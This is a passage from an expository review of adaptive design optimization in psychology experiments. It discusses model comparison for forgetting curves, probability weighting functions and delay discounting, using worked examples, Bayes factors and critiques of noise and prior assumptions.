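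Sanchez and colleagues then tried a harder problem with five models of how the brain learns the frequency of a rare stimulus. In one model, the brain learns nothing. In the other four, it learns either slowly or quickly, and either does or doesn't keep track of how unstable the frequency is. The data were simulated brain responses that were larger for more surprising stimuli. They ran 75 experiments of 350 trials, 15 for each model, and called an experiment inconclusive if the true model did not reach a probability of 0.95.

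| Design | Inconclusive experiments out of 75 |
|---|---|
| Rare stimulus at a constant frequency | 37 |
| Frequency changes at preset times | 11 |
| ADO | 2 |

Researchers could have achieved most of the improvement over the constant design without ADO. The models that track instability differ from the others only when the frequency changes, so an experimenter who understood them would have included some changes. The advantage of ADO therefore depends on the quality of the fixed design used for comparison. *Computational optimization of associative learning experiments* makes a similar point about optimized designs in general. If a hand-made design already separates a few models almost perfectly, optimization cannot noticeably improve it, and if the data are very noisy, every design may do badly.

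### Thirty questions for the wrong list of rivals

Richard Gonzalez of the University of Michigan and the Ohio State psychologists extended ADO to choices between gambles in *Optimal Decision Stimuli for Risky Choice Experiments*, published in *Management Science* in 2013. In their simulations, they used it to discriminate between four theories:

- expected utility
- weighted expected utility, in which each prize has a weight that increases or reduces the influence of its probability
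- original prospect theory, which transforms the probability of each prize separately
- cumulative prospect theory, which transforms the probability of winning at least a given amount

Original and cumulative prospect theory can give the same prize very different weights. In a gamble with a 5 percent chance of $100, a 5 percent chance of $50 and otherwise nothing, the original theory gives both prizes a weight of 0.13, using Tversky and Kahneman's weighting function at γ = 0.61. With the same function, the cumulative theory gives the $50 prize the weight of a 10 percent chance minus the weight of a 5 percent chance, which is about 0.05. The two theories give identical weights when a gamble has only one prize, so such gambles can't tell them apart.

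The same group also ran simulations on the form of the weighting function within cumulative prospect theory. They began with an easy case, comparing only expected utility and Tversky and Kahneman's function. Every question offered two gambles over the same three prizes, with the utility of the middle prize halfway between the other two. Under expected utility, moving a 0.1 chance from the middle prize to the best one makes up for moving 0.1 from the middle prize to the worst, whatever the starting gamble. Under Tversky and Kahneman's function, the amount needed to make up for that loss depends on the starting gamble.

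The simulated person answered 30 questions in each run. When the person followed Tversky and Kahneman's function with γ = 0.71 and made no errors, ADO chose pairs of gambles that exposed the varying rate of exchange. When the person followed expected utility, ADO chose different pairs, which tested whether the rate was constant for all kinds of gambles.

In a third run, the person again followed Tversky and Kahneman's function but gave the opposite of the preferred answer 25 percent of the time. With this error rate, one answer can supply at most 0.19 bits of information, compared with one bit from an error-free answer. Even if the two models predict opposite preferences with certainty, an answer only triples the odds of the model it agrees with, so an error divides the true model's odds by three. The probability of the true model rose more slowly than before and sometimes fell, but ADO had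 separated the two models by the end.

The researchers then analyzed the same 30 answers with five candidates instead of two, adding the one- and two-parameter versions of Prelec's function and a function that is linear in log-odds. Each candidate started with a probability of 0.2. After the 30 answers, the true function's probability was only 0.29, which corresponds to a Bayes factor of about 1.6 over the average of its rivals.

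The person and the answers had not changed. The questions had given strong evidence against expected utility, so most of the remaining 0.71 must have gone to the three added functions, which can come very close to the true one. For probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9, Prelec's one-parameter function with r = 0.66 stays within about one percentage point of the function that generated the answers. Expected utility, which uses the probabilities unchanged, differs from it by as much as 12 points. ADO had been set up to choose questions that would reveal the 12-point gap, but not the one-point gap.

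A design is therefore optimal only for distinguishing the models the experimenter chose to compare. A near-certain result in a two-model comparison means that one model is much better than the other, but a model similar to the better one might have done just as well. If the simulated person had followed Prelec's function, the two-model comparison would probably have favored Tversky and Kahneman's function with similar confidence.

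In the group's main simulations, ADO chose questions to separate the competing functions from the start and conclusively identified the one that had generated the data, so this result does not mean that the five functions are impossible to tell apart. An experimenter who thinks of a new rival halfway through can add it to the list, update all the probabilities with the answers so far, and let ADO choose the remaining questions with the new rival included. If the experimenter leaves the rival out until the final analysis, ADO cannot choose questions to separate it from the other functions.

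### Assumptions about the true model and the noise

In all of these recovery simulations, the candidates in the final analysis included the model that generated the answers. With real people, the true model may not be among the candidates, a problem that *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data* calls "the elephant in the room". A comparison of models identifies only the best of those the experimenter included.

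Navarro and colleagues found a likely example among 77 published data sets. Ten of the sets looked unlike anything their four forgetting models would plausibly generate. Noise could explain some of these, but three came from nearly identical experiments with 100 participants each and showed smooth, almost matching curves. The researchers who collected those data had concluded that the sum of exponentials described them very well, because it accounted for more than 90 percent of the variation. If ADO had been comparing the four models on such people, it could still have given one of them a probability close to 1.

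The analysis also used the right description of the noise, or a close approximation to it. In the gambling simulations, the chance of an error was the same for every pair of gambles. Real errors may be more common when two gambles are nearly equal in value, as the logistic choice rule predicts. Under a constant error rate, repeating a question helps only until the experimenter is sure which gamble the person prefers. This may be why the models' probabilities stopped changing when the Ohio State group simulated an experiment that kept repeating a fixed set of gambles under a constant error rate. Under the logistic rule, further repetitions still help because they show how often the person chooses the less preferred gamble, and so how far apart the two values are.

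Success in these simulations is therefore a minimum requirement. A method that can't find the true model when every assumption holds is unlikely to work with people. Even a method that succeeds here may still fail when an assumption is false, which is why Sloman and colleagues ran simulations with deliberately wrong priors.

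## Experiments with people on forgetting

Cavagnaro and colleagues first used ADO with people in 2009, to compare the power, exponential and hyperbolic models of forgetting. They ran the same experiment four times, each time with five new undergraduates. The power model came out well ahead in two of the runs, and the other two had no clear winner.

### The task and the choice of delays

On each trial, a participant studied six common one-syllable nouns on a screen, shown at two words per second, and then had five seconds to rehearse them. Other words followed at one per second for the length of the delay, and the participant had to say each one aloud, which made it hard to keep rehearsing the nouns. The participant then had up to 60 seconds to type the six nouns, and only those typed correctly counted as remembered.

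The computer chose three delays between 1 and 40 seconds for each participant. Nine lists at each delay gave 54 recall attempts per delay, or 162 per participant. The computer updated its probabilities only after a participant had finished, then chose the delays for the next one. Each replication started from the same priors and used no data from the others. In all, 20 people made 3,240 recall attempts.

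The parameter priors came from a very similar experiment that the psychologists John Wixted and Ebbe Ebbesen published in 1991. Cavagnaro and colleagues gave each prior the same mean and variance as that parameter's best-fitting values for the individual participants in that experiment.

ADO controlled only the length of the delays. The researchers decided how many delays to test and how many lists to use at each. Testing a single delay per participant would have required more participants to cover as many delays. Testing more than three would have slowed the search for the best combination.

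### Two clear results and two unclear ones

The table gives the probability of each model at the end of each replication. All three models started at one third.

| Replication | Power | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.093 | 0.525 | 0.382 |
| 2 | 0.886 | 0.029 | 0.085 |
| 3 | 0.151 | 0.343 | 0.507 |
| 4 | 0.996 | 0.001 | 0.003 |

In replication 2, the Bayes factor for the power model was about 31 over the exponential model and 10 over the hyperbolic model, which is strong evidence on Jeffreys's scale. In replication 4, the corresponding factors were about 990 and 340, which is decisive. (The article's text swaps the models for these last two figures, which does not match its table of probabilities.) The largest Bayes factor was 5.6 in replication 1, for the exponential model over the power model, and 3.3 in replication 3, for the hyperbolic model over the power model.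 Neither of these factors is large enough to rule out any of the three models.

Each replication used 810 recall attempts. In the earlier simulation, ADO needed only 90 to give the true model a probability above 0.95, but it was separating two models instead of three.

Cavagnaro and colleagues concluded that replications 2 and 4 supported the power model more definitively than any earlier experiment they knew of, but that the other two replications tempered this conclusion. If one model is true of everybody, and each replication has its own parameter values, the Bayes factors from the four replications can be multiplied. The product favors the power model over the hyperbolic model by about 250 to 1 and over the exponential model by about 2,400 to 1. Almost all of this support comes from the five people in replication 4. Without them, the product slightly favors the hyperbolic model over the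 power model, by 1.3 to 1, and favors the power model over the exponential model by only 2.4 to 1.

### How one participant changed the result

Because replications 2 and 3 started with identical priors, the computer chose the same delays of 1, 7 and 12 seconds for the first participant in each. Under those priors, the power model predicted a much steeper drop over the first 12 seconds than its rivals did. Both participants' scores moderately favored the power model.

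The computer then kept the 1-second delay and lengthened the other two, to 11 and 36 seconds in replication 2 and to 9 and 35 seconds in replication 3. The two sets differ because the first participants' scores differed.

| Replication and stage | Delays (seconds) | Power | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, after one participant | 1, 7, 12 | 0.584 | 0.107 | 0.309 |
| 2, after two participants | 1, 11, 36 | 0.911 | 0.010 | 0.079 |
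| 2, after all five | | 0.886 | 0.029 | 0.085 |
| 3, after one participant | 1, 7, 12 | 0.543 | 0.173 | 0.284 |
| 3, after two participants | 1, 9, 35 | 0.098 | 0.336 | 0.566 |
| 3, after all five | | 0.151 | 0.343 | 0.507 |

A hypothetical example helps explain the move to longer delays. Suppose a participant follows a power curve with a = 0.9 and b = 0.4 and recalls 37, 21 and 17 of the 54 words after 1, 7 and 12 seconds. All three models can fit these scores fairly closely, but their fitted curves diverge at longer delays. At 35 seconds, the power curve predicts about 12 words, the hyperbolic curve 8 and the exponential curve 3, so a long delay is now a good test of which model is right.

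In replication 2, the second participant remembered many words after the long delay, and the power model's probability rose to 0.911. In replication 3, the second participant remembered fewer words overall, especially after the long delay, and the power model's probability fell from 0.543 to 0.098. This participant's answers gave a Bayes factor of about 11 against the power model, compared with either rival.

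In each replication, the second participant's data largely decided the result. Data from the remaining three participants changed it little, and in replication 2 they reduced the power model's lead over the exponential model by a factor of three.

### Five people analyzed as one

Cavagnaro and colleagues suggest that differences between participants caused the inconsistent results. The scores of the second participants in replications 2 and 3 were nearly as far apart as the models' noise allows. If people vary more than the models assume, an extreme score caused by noise can count as evidence for the wrong model.

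The way the experiment passed information between participants made this more likely. After the first participant, each model's parameter distribution narrowed around values that fit that person's scores. The computer then used the narrowed distribution to predict the next person's scores, which is right only if both people have the same parameter values. Otherwise, the update can treat a difference in how fast two people forget as a difference in the shape of the forgetting curve.

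The invented participant shows how large the error can be. Suppose the next person also follows a power curve but forgets faster, with b = 0.7, and so recalls about 4 of the 54 words after 35 seconds. Of the curves fitted to the first person, the power curve predicted 12 words and the exponential curve predicted 3. If the experimenter keeps both curves at their best fit to the first person, the second person's scores at 1, 9 and 35 seconds are about 30 times as probable under the exponential curve as under the power curve, even though both people follow a power curve. The computer in the real experiment allowed for some remaining uncertainty about the parameters, which would reduce the error but not remove it.

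The same mistake can favor the power model. Suppose two people forget exponentially, both with a = 0.72, but the first has b = 0.073 and the second has b = 0.03. After 36 seconds, the second person recalls about 13 words. An exponential curve fitted to the first person's scores at 1, 7 and 12 seconds predicts 3, while a power curve fitted to the same scores predicts 12. So differences between people could have produced the success in replication 2 as well as the failure in replication 3.

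Cavagnaro and colleagues also raise the possibility that most people forget according to the power model while a minority follow an exponential or hyperbolic curve. In that case, no single model would be right for a whole group, and the result would depend on who took part.

They suggest testing the same person at every stage. The parameters would then stay the same, and the experimenter could classify each person separately. But this takes much more of each participant's time. One stage of 27 lists could last more than half an hour if the participant used the full minute for every recall, so five stages could take about three hours. Kim and colleagues' hierarchical version of ADO is another option, because it lets each new participant have different parameter values.

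Testing one person throughout would still leave some extra noise. The models treat each word as an independent coin toss, but people study and recall the six words of a list together, and a moment's inattention can make them miss several. If the correlation between words on the same list were 0.1, scores would have 1.5 times the variance that the models assume. Roughly corrected for this, a Bayes factor of 30 would fall to about 10. Cavagnaro and colleagues found that the overall noise was high but compatible with independent tosses, so any such correlation was probably not large. With so few scores per replication, though, they could easily have missed a small one.

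The researchers also expected the choice of prior to matter little, because participants' answers would soon outweigh all but the most unsuitable priors. Later simulations with wrong priors cast doubt on this for model discrimination. It was already doubtful in this experiment, because the prior for every participant after the first was based on earlier participants' answers.

### A short list of rivals

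The delays, like the questions in the gambling simulations, were optimal only for telling apart the models being compared, so any serious competitor should be included from the start. For the same reason, Cavagnaro and colleagues recommend ADO for confirmatory research, in which earlier work has already narrowed the field to a few strong competitors, and not for exploring which models might be worth considering.

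By that standard, their own list is open to question. Rubin and Wenzel (1996), in *One Hundred Years of Forgetting*, fitted 105 two-parameter functions to 210 published data sets. The best fits came from four functions:

- the logarithmic function
- the power function
- an exponential function of the square root of time
- a hyperbolic function of the square root of time

Of the top four models, only the power function was among the three candidates in the ADO experiment. The ordinary exponential and hyperbolic curves, which use time rather than its square root, did not make the top four. The power model may therefore have won two replications without being compared with the strongest available rivals.

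The logarithmic function would have been much harder to distinguish from the power function than the exponential was. Between 1 and 40 seconds, the curve p = 0.665 − 0.13 ln t stays within about two percentage points of a power curve with a = 0.9 and b = 0.4, while the closest exponential curve differs from that power curve by about eight points at some delays. With 54 recall attempts, the standard error of a measured recall rate is around six points, so data from a participant who forgot logarithmically could have looked very much like data from one whose forgetting followed a power function.

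Later research has not removed the difficulty. *Effect of levels-of-processing on rates of forgetting* reports an experiment that tested recognition of studied material after four delays, including 30 minutes and 24 hours. Of the four functions compared, the power function fitted best. When people had processed the material deeply, it accounted for about 45 percent of the variation, compared with 30 percent for a straight line. The logarithmic function also fitted reasonably well, and better than the exponential. But the power curve tended to be too high at 30 minutes and too low at 24 hours. This consistent error suggests that the true curve has a somewhat different shape, at least over hours rather than seconds, though it could also come from averaging over people who forget at different speeds.

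### A comparison with non-adaptive experiments

The 2009 experiment had no control group, so it could not show whether ADO's delays were better than an ordinary set. Cavagnaro, Pitt and Myung made that comparison in a 2011 follow-up, *Model Discrimination Through Adaptive Experimentation*. They narrowed the candidates to the power and exponential models and compared ADO with two non-adaptive ways of choosing the delays. ADO separated the models more decisively than either control, and its results clearly favored the power model. From their analyses, they attributed part of this advantage to ADO's ability to adjust the delays to individual differences.

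This is better evidence for ADO than the first experiment because it compares ADO with alternatives on real people, whose noise and parameter values nobody had specified in advance. It also fits the 2009 diagnosis that differences between people had harmed ADO when it used one person's answers to choose and interpret the next person's test. Those differences become an advantage when the computer can fit the delays to the individual.

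Together, the two studies make it unlikely that the simple exponential model describes most people's memory over the first 40 seconds. They provide less evidence about the hyperbolic model, because the 2011 comparison left it out. In the earlier study, it came first in replication 3 and second in the two replications that the power model won.

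## Experiments with people on risky and delayed rewards

When the Ohio State group applied ADO to gambles and delayed rewards, they analyzed each participant separately. This kept one person's answers from distorting the questions or conclusions for the next, a problem in the first forgetting experiment. It also allowed the researchers to find that different people follow different models, both for gambles and for delayed rewards.

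### Five ways to weight a probability

In 2013, the group published an experiment with people on the form of the probability weighting function. All the candidates were versions of cumulative prospect theory, and they differed only in how they turn a probability p into a weight w(p):

- expected utility, which leaves p unchanged
- Tversky and Kahneman's function, which has one parameter
- Prelec's one-parameter function, w(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^r)
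- Prelec's two-parameter function, w(p) = exp(−s(−ln p)^r)
- the function that is linear in log-odds, which also has two parameters

The second parameter matters because people can differ both in how curved their weighting function is and in how high it lies. In Prelec's one-parameter function, r changes the curvature, but a probability of 0.37 always has a weight of 0.37. The two-parameter version adds s, which moves the whole curve up or down. With r at 0.6, a probability of 0.5 has a weight of 0.45 if s is 1, 0.35 if s is 1.3, and 0.57 if s is 0.7. No positive value of r in the one-parameter version gives a probability of 0.5 a weight as low as 0.35.

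Each question offered two gambles over the same three prizes. With the prizes fixed, the chances of the best and worst prizes fully describe a gamble. Economists plot such gambles as points in a triangle named after Jacob Marschak and Mark Machina. The experimenters used probabilities in steps of 0.1, which gives 66 possible gambles. They left out pairs in which one gamble stochastically dominates the other, for example by having a 0.1 higher chance of the best prize and a 0.1 lower chance of the worst. Every version of cumulative prospect theory predicts that people will prefer the dominating gamble, so these pairs cannot distinguish the five candidate models.

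Unlike in the simulations, the experimenters could not know in advance how a real person would value the middle prize. Someone who prefers the safer gamble may value the middle prize highly, or may give little weight to the chance of the best prize. Separating these explanations requires choices from different parts of the triangle.

Different participants followed different functions. Prelec's two-parameter function and the linear-in-log-odds function came out best most often, which suggests that one parameter is too few for many people. Telling which of these two describes a given person is harder. With the parameter values compared earlier, their curves stay within about two percentage points of each other for probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9. They differ more at the extremes, where a 1 percent chance has a weight of 0.08 under Prelec's function and 0.05 under the other. Questions that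 vary probability in steps of 0.1 cannot test those extremes. ADO separated the two functions in the group's simulations, but a person with these parameters would be hard to classify.

### When the better fit loses

For participants 9 and 13, expected utility ended with the highest posterior probability even though a more complex function fitted their choices better. This can happen because marginal likelihoods penalize flexible models, as in the earlier example of recall rates.

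Suppose people choose against their preference 10 percent of the time, and a two-parameter function at its best values matches one more of a person's answers than expected utility does. The answers are then nine times as probable under the function at those values as under expected utility. But if only 5 percent of the function's prior lies on values that do this well, and the other 95 percent lies on values that match two fewer answers than expected utility, the function's marginal likelihood is only 0.46 times that of expected utility. The answers then favor expected utility by about 2.2 to 1.

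The result in such a case depends heavily on the prior. If 20 percent of the prior had been on the good values instead of 5 percent, the two-parameter function would have been favored by 1.8 to 1. The researchers had given the parameters flat priors over wide ranges, which favors the simpler model in close cases. The choices of participants 9 and 13 are best read as giving no good reason to add a weighting function, which is a weaker claim than saying that these participants weight probabilities accurately.

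The researchers also repeated the analysis with a sixth candidate, a "null" model in which every choice is a coin toss. It mattered for only one person, participant 15, for whom it reached a posterior probability of 0.47. This person may have misunderstood the instructions, stopped paying attention or chosen at random. Without the null model, the analysis would have divided all the probability among five theories of careful choice and ranked one of them first.

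A null model is a simple safeguard, but it detects only people whose choices look random, not those who consistently follow a rule missing from the candidate models. All five weighting functions belong to cumulative prospect theory, so the experiment could not test that theory against others. Psychologists have since found lotteries on which the theory predicts choices poorly and models of gradually accumulating evidence do better.

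The theory also allows other probability weighting functions. *Probability Weighting Functions Derived from Hyperbolic Time Discounting* derives one by replacing the delay in a hyperbolic discounting formula with −ln p. The idea is that an unlikely prize resembles a delayed one, because a person would have to play many times before winning it. The study compared six functions on data from 50 people and 165 gambles, without adaptive questions.

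In 2012, Debajyoti Ray, Colin Camerer and colleagues ran an adaptive experiment on risky choice, called BROAD, with a different rule for choosing questions. Their method groups hypotheses by theory. Each group contains every version of its theory, including the patterns of answers that noise might produce. The computer links every hypothesis to every hypothesis in the other groups, and an answer cuts a link when it rules out the hypothesis at either end. The best question is the one expected to cut the most links, weighted by the probabilities of the hypotheses they connect.

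Under this rule, a question can score well even if its mutual information is zero. Suppose an answer rules out half of the hypotheses in each of two groups. The odds between the theories stay the same, so the answer gives no information about which is right. But because half of each group survives, only a quarter of the links remain. The surviving hypotheses may be easier to separate with the next question. The link-cutting measure also has a mathematical property that limits how much worse greedy choice can be than the best sequence of questions. ADO has no such guarantee for model discrimination, as the example of the question worth asking only twice showed.

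BROAD compared six theories and classified most participants after only 30 choices. Most of them maximized expected value or followed one of two versions of prospect theory. The six theories differ from one another more than five weighting functions within one theory do, so the short experiment drew coarser distinctions.

### Six ways to discount a delay

*On the functional form of temporal discounting* (Cavagnaro, 2016) describes an ADO experiment that compared six popular models of how people value delayed rewards. Each model gives the fraction of its value that a reward keeps after a delay t. The study first tested ADO against several non-adaptive designs in simulations and then used it with people.

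| Model | Fraction of value kept after delay t |
|---|---|
| Exponential | e^(−rt) |
| Hyperbolic | 1/(1 + kt) |
| Generalized hyperbolic | 1/(1 + kt)^s |
| Constant sensitivity | e^(−(rt)^s) |
| Quasi-hyperbolic | 1 if t = 0, otherwise βδ^t |
| Double exponential | p·e^(−rt) + (1 − p)·e^(−qt) |

The constant-sensitivity model is an exponential model in which people perceive time as stretched or compressed. In the quasi-hyperbolic model, every delayed reward loses a fixed share of its value, and the rest of the decline is exponential. The double exponential model mixes a patient and an impatient way of valuing the future.

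Four of the other five models contain the exponential model as a special or limiting case. For example, the quasi-hyperbolic model becomes exponential when β is 1, and the constant-sensitivity model does when s is 1. As with the sum of exponentials in the forgetting simulations, an experimenter who judged models by fit alone would therefore never choose the exponential model.

Some rival explanations share a formula. *Variable time preference*, by He, Golman and Bhatia, points out that the generalized hyperbolic model is equivalent to exponential discounting by a person who perceives time logarithmically. One explanation concerns how people value the future and the other how long a delay feels to them, but both predict the same choices between delayed rewards, so no sequence of questions about such choices, adaptive or not, could tell them apart.

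Each participant in the 2016 experiment answered 80 questions. The computer used the first 60 to estimate the models' parameters and the last 20 mainly to tell the models apart. Estimation came first because a question that separates two models often does so only for people with particular parameter values.

Suppose an experimenter offers $10 now or $100 in 100 days to someone who might be a hyperbolic discounter with k = 0.05 or an exponential discounter with k = 0.035. The delayed reward is worth about $17 now under the first model and $3 under the second. With a logistic choice rule in which β is 0.2 per dollar, the person waits with probability 0.79 under the hyperbolic model and 0.20 under the exponential. If the two models are equally probable beforehand, the person's choice provides an average of 0.27 bits of information about which model is correct.

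Now suppose the experimenter does not know the discount rate, and in each model it could equally well be five times higher or lower. Both models then predict that very patient people would wait and very impatient people would take the $10. The average probabilities of waiting become 0.67 and 0.44, and the same question gives only 0.04 bits of information. Estimating the rate first makes the question about seven times as informative. It also makes the later questions depend more on the person's own answers and less on a prior that may be badly chosen.

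Cavagnaro reports that none of the six models fully accounted for the range of behavior across participants. This is a stronger result than finding that different models best describe different people, because it means that none of the six formulas can vary in all the ways that people do. Adaptive experiments that assume no particular formula have since found systematic patterns that virtually all the standard models rule out.

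*A Model Guided Approach to Evoke Homogeneous Behavior* did find one type of model that was best overall, but by a different standard, which was how well each model predicted choices not used to fit it. The best were the hyperboloid models, which raise part of the hyperbolic formula to a power. The two results are compatible, since a formula can predict a group's choices best on average and still be wrong for some of its members.

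### Do people discount at all?

All six candidates assume that a person works out what each reward is worth now and then compares the two values. Ericson, White and colleagues (2015), in *Money Earlier or Later?*, tested a model called ITCH, for intertemporal choice heuristic, in which people never do this. They compare the two amounts with each other and the two delays with each other, both as differences and as proportions. For a reward x₁ at time t₁ and a larger reward x₂ at a later time t₂, the probability of waiting is

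P(wait) = L[b₀ + b₁(x₂ − x₁) + b₂(x₂ − x₁)/x* + b₃(t₂ − t₁) + b₄(t₂ − t₁)/t*]

Here L is the logistic function, x* is the average of the two amounts, t* is the average of the two delays, and the b's are weights. The first weight, b₀, represents a tendency to wait or not, whatever the rewards are.

This model reproduces the pattern that psychologists usually take as evidence for hyperbolic discounting. In one of Ericson and colleagues' examples, a person choosing between $10 today and $20 tomorrow waits with probability 0.68. When the choice is between $10 in 10 days and $20 in 11 days, the probability rises to 0.72. The delays still differ by one day, but that day is now a small proportion of the total delay.

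The researchers recruited 1,000 online workers, who each answered 25 hypothetical questions in one of five wordings, such as "$10 in 4 weeks" or "$5 plus an additional 100% in 4 weeks". They fitted every model to a random three quarters of the data, used it to predict the remaining quarter, and repeated this 100 times. Their main measure was the average distance between the predicted probability of waiting and the actual choice, coded as 0 or 1.

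ITCH had an average error of 0.400 on the pooled data, and two other heuristic models had errors of 0.408 and 0.458. The exponential, hyperbolic and quasi-hyperbolic models all had errors of about 0.492, which was worse than the 0.467 of a baseline that always predicted the overall rate of waiting.

Such a poor result is suspicious for models that hundreds of studies have used, and a supplementary analysis by Ericson and colleagues suggests a reason. The standard logistic rule makes the probability of an error depend on the difference between two values in dollars, but the rewards in this experiment ran from one cent to $100,000. If β is 0.1 per dollar, a person picks a reward worth $20 over one worth $10 with probability 0.73, and picks one worth $20,000 over one worth $10,000 with virtual certainty. A smaller β would make the large choices more realistic but the small ones nearly random.

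Ericson and colleagues also tried a rule in which errors depend on the ratio of the two values, so these two choices are equally difficult. The table gives the average errors on the pooled data.

| Model | Errors depend on the difference | Errors depend on the ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 0.492 | 0.417 |
| Hyperbolic | 0.492 | 0.413 |
| Quasi-hyperbolic | 0.492 | 0.411 |

This change removed about 85 percent of the hyperbolic model's disadvantage against ITCH without altering how the model valued future rewards. ITCH's proportional terms had let it respond to ratios from the start, so the original comparison tested assumptions about noise as well as value. ITCH still came first, but it beat the best discounting model by little more than one percentage point.

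Wulff and van den Bos (2018), in *Modeling choices in delay discounting*, reanalyzed the same data. They gave the discounting models a choice rule based on ratios, removed b₀ and its equivalents from the heuristic models, fitted each person separately, and replaced the measure of error. With these changes, all the discounting models predicted better than the heuristics, which reversed the earlier ranking.

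The measure of error matters because the average distance between predicted probabilities and actual choices favors overconfident predictions. If a person waits 70 percent of the time, a model that correctly predicts 0.7 has an average error of 0.42, while a model that always predicts 1 has an error of only 0.30. Wulff and van den Bos used the negative logarithm of the probability a model gave to the actual choice. On that measure, where lower is better, the correct prediction scores 0.61 and a prediction of 0.99 scores 1.39.

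Wulff and van den Bos do not claim to have settled the question in favor of discounting models. Other assumptions might change the models' ranking again, and a heuristic model still fitted a substantial minority of participants best. But every kind of model predicted much better when they fitted it to individuals, which suggests, as the ADO experiments do, that people differ in how they choose.

They also criticize the questions, in which the amounts went up to about four times a typical American's yearly income but the longest wait was only six weeks. Exponential and hyperbolic curves can differ only a little over six weeks, which may be why the exponential model did surprisingly well. Ericson and colleagues had drawn the questions at random so that the four comparisons in ITCH would vary independently. This helps to estimate the weights in ITCH but does not target the differences between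 models. ADO, given both kinds of model, would have searched for questions on which their predictions differ.

### How changing patience imitates a hyperbola

He and colleagues studied a different kind of noise, random variation in the discount rate. Most discounting models assume that a person has one fixed rate and makes occasional errors in acting on it. Their variable exponential model keeps the logistic errors but lets the rate vary at random from trial to trial, because a person's mood or attention may change. Discounting in this model is exponential on any single trial but can look hyperbolic over many trials.

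In one of their examples, a person chooses between $5 now and $10 in a month, and then between $5 in one month and $10 in two. Let δ be the fraction of its value that a reward keeps for each month of delay. An exponential discounter with δ fixed at 0.48 slightly prefers the $5 both times. With β at 1 in the logistic rule, this person waits for the $10 with probability 0.45 in the first choice and 0.48 in the second.

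In a simpler version of the variable model, δ is 0.23 on half of the trials and 0.73 on the other half. The average is still 0.48.

| δ | Value of $10 minus value of $5, first choice | Chance of waiting | Value of $10 minus value of $5, second choice | Chance of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.23 | −$2.70 | 0.06 | −$0.62 | 0.35 |
| 0.73 | $2.30 | 0.91 | $1.68 | 0.84 |
| Average | | 0.49 | | 0.60 |

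This person usually takes the $5 when it is available now, but usually waits for the $10 when both rewards are a month further away. An experimenter would see a preference reversal, the classic sign of hyperbolic discounting. The reversal occurs because, on impatient trials, the extra month greatly reduces the value of both rewards and leaves little difference between them. The person then only weakly prefers the $5 and often picks the $10 by mistake. On patient trials, the preference for the $10 remains strong.

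The effect needs both kinds of randomness. Without logistic errors, the person would wait in both choices whenever δ was above 0.5 and take the $5 in both whenever it was below. The strength of the preference would no longer matter, so the reversal would disappear.

For very noisy choosers, the imitation can be almost perfect. Suppose a person's exponential rate k changes from trial to trial and follows an exponential probability distribution with a mean of 0.05 per day. Averaged over that distribution, the present value of an amount A after D days is exactly A/(1 + 0.05D), which is the hyperbolic formula. And when β is small, the logistic rule is nearly a straight line, so that

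P(choose X) ≈ 1/2 + (β/4)(V_X − V_Y)

The average chance of choosing a reward then depends only on the average values. The person's choice frequencies will nearly match those of a hyperbolic discounter with k = 0.05, whatever amounts and delays the experimenter uses.

This is a form of model mimicry that comes from the choice rule, like the randomly varying utility functions that Wilcox studied for gambles. It is a particular danger for ADO, which takes each model's choice rule as given. If the candidates are exponential and hyperbolic models with ordinary logistic noise, and the participant is a variable exponential discounter, ADO can find questions whose answers strongly favor the hyperbolic model. That model's posterior probability may approach 1, but it will not show whether the person has a hyperbolic discount function or an exponential one that fluctuates.

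He and colleagues fitted the variable exponential model and several rivals to data from 39 students in one experiment and 42 in another. Each student answered 60 questions four times each. The table gives the logarithm of each model's marginal likelihood, summed over participants, and the percentage of participants for whom the model was best. Logarithms closer to zero are better. The percentages do not add up to 100 because the table omits three other models in the comparison.

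| Model | Log marginal likelihood, experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Best for, experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperbolic | −3274 | −3746 | 10% | 14% |
| Generalized hyperbolic | −3052 | −3428 | 38% | 19% |
| Exponential | −3070 | −3401 | 10% | 26% |
| Variable exponential | −3011 | −3391 | 21% | 24% |

The variable exponential model had the best total across participants in both experiments. It led the generalized hyperbolic model by 41 log units in the first and 37 in the second, which would be overwhelming if one model had to describe everybody. But the generalized hyperbolic model was best for nearly twice as many people in the first experiment, and the plain exponential model was best for the most people in the second. These counts can disagree with the total because a few participants with very strong evidence can decide it. In the first experiment, for example, 18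 people favored the variable exponential model over the simple hyperbolic model and 20 favored the opposite, but the evidence from the 18 was much stronger on average.

Participants also showed little hyperbolic behavior. When the sooner reward moved from now to nine months away, the share of choices to wait rose only from 65.9 to 67.8 percent in the first experiment and from 47.6 to 49.1 percent in the second. The experiments are therefore better evidence that discount rates fluctuate than that these fluctuations explain the strong preference reversals found in other studies.

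Choices with an obviously worse option can help separate the two kinds of noise. With δ at 0.5, a person values $10 now at $2.50 more than either $15 in a month or $7.50 now. Under ordinary logistic noise, the person makes mistakes equally often against either alternative. But nobody prefers $7.50 now to $10 now, however patient they are, so fluctuating patience produces mistakes only when the alternative is $15 in a month. He and colleagues calculate that with δ varying between 0.25 and 0.75, the person picks the $10 in 80 percent of choices against the delayed $15 and in 92 percent against the $7.50.

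Participants chose an option that was both smaller and later 3.8 percent of the time in one experiment and 4.7 percent in the other. The variable exponential model predicted 6.1 and 5.5 percent, respectively, while the simple hyperbolic model predicted 11.6 and 8.6 percent. The variable exponential model made better predictions even when the researchers left these questions out of the fitting.

A third experiment, with 48 students, tested a rule called strong stochastic transitivity. If a person chooses A over B at least half the time and B over C at least half the time, they should choose A over C at least as often as the more frequent of those two choices. Models with a fixed discount rate and logistic errors always satisfy this rule. Students broke it in 39 of the 46 sets of three options that allowed a test. Chance explains some of these violations, since each frequency came from only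 ten choices, but a Bayesian analysis gave substantial evidence of a violation in 18 sets and of conformity in only four. He and colleagues note that models in which a person's attention moves at random between time periods can also produce such violations.

The gambling experiment had left out the equivalent questions. All five weighting functions predict that people will reject dominated gambles, so excluding these gambles was efficient for telling the functions apart. But people's answers might have shown whether the description of noise was right. An experimenter who doubts the choice rule can include different choice rules as separate candidates, and dominated options can then help ADO distinguish between them.

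### Measuring one person's discount rate

Many researchers and clinicians want to measure how steeply a person discounts rather than compare models, for example because steep discounting is associated with addiction. ADO can do this efficiently if they assume one model. In *Rapid, precise, and reliable measurement of delay discounting*, Ahn, Gu and colleagues (2020) assumed the hyperbolic model with a logistic choice rule and used ADO to choose questions for estimating its two parameters, k and β.

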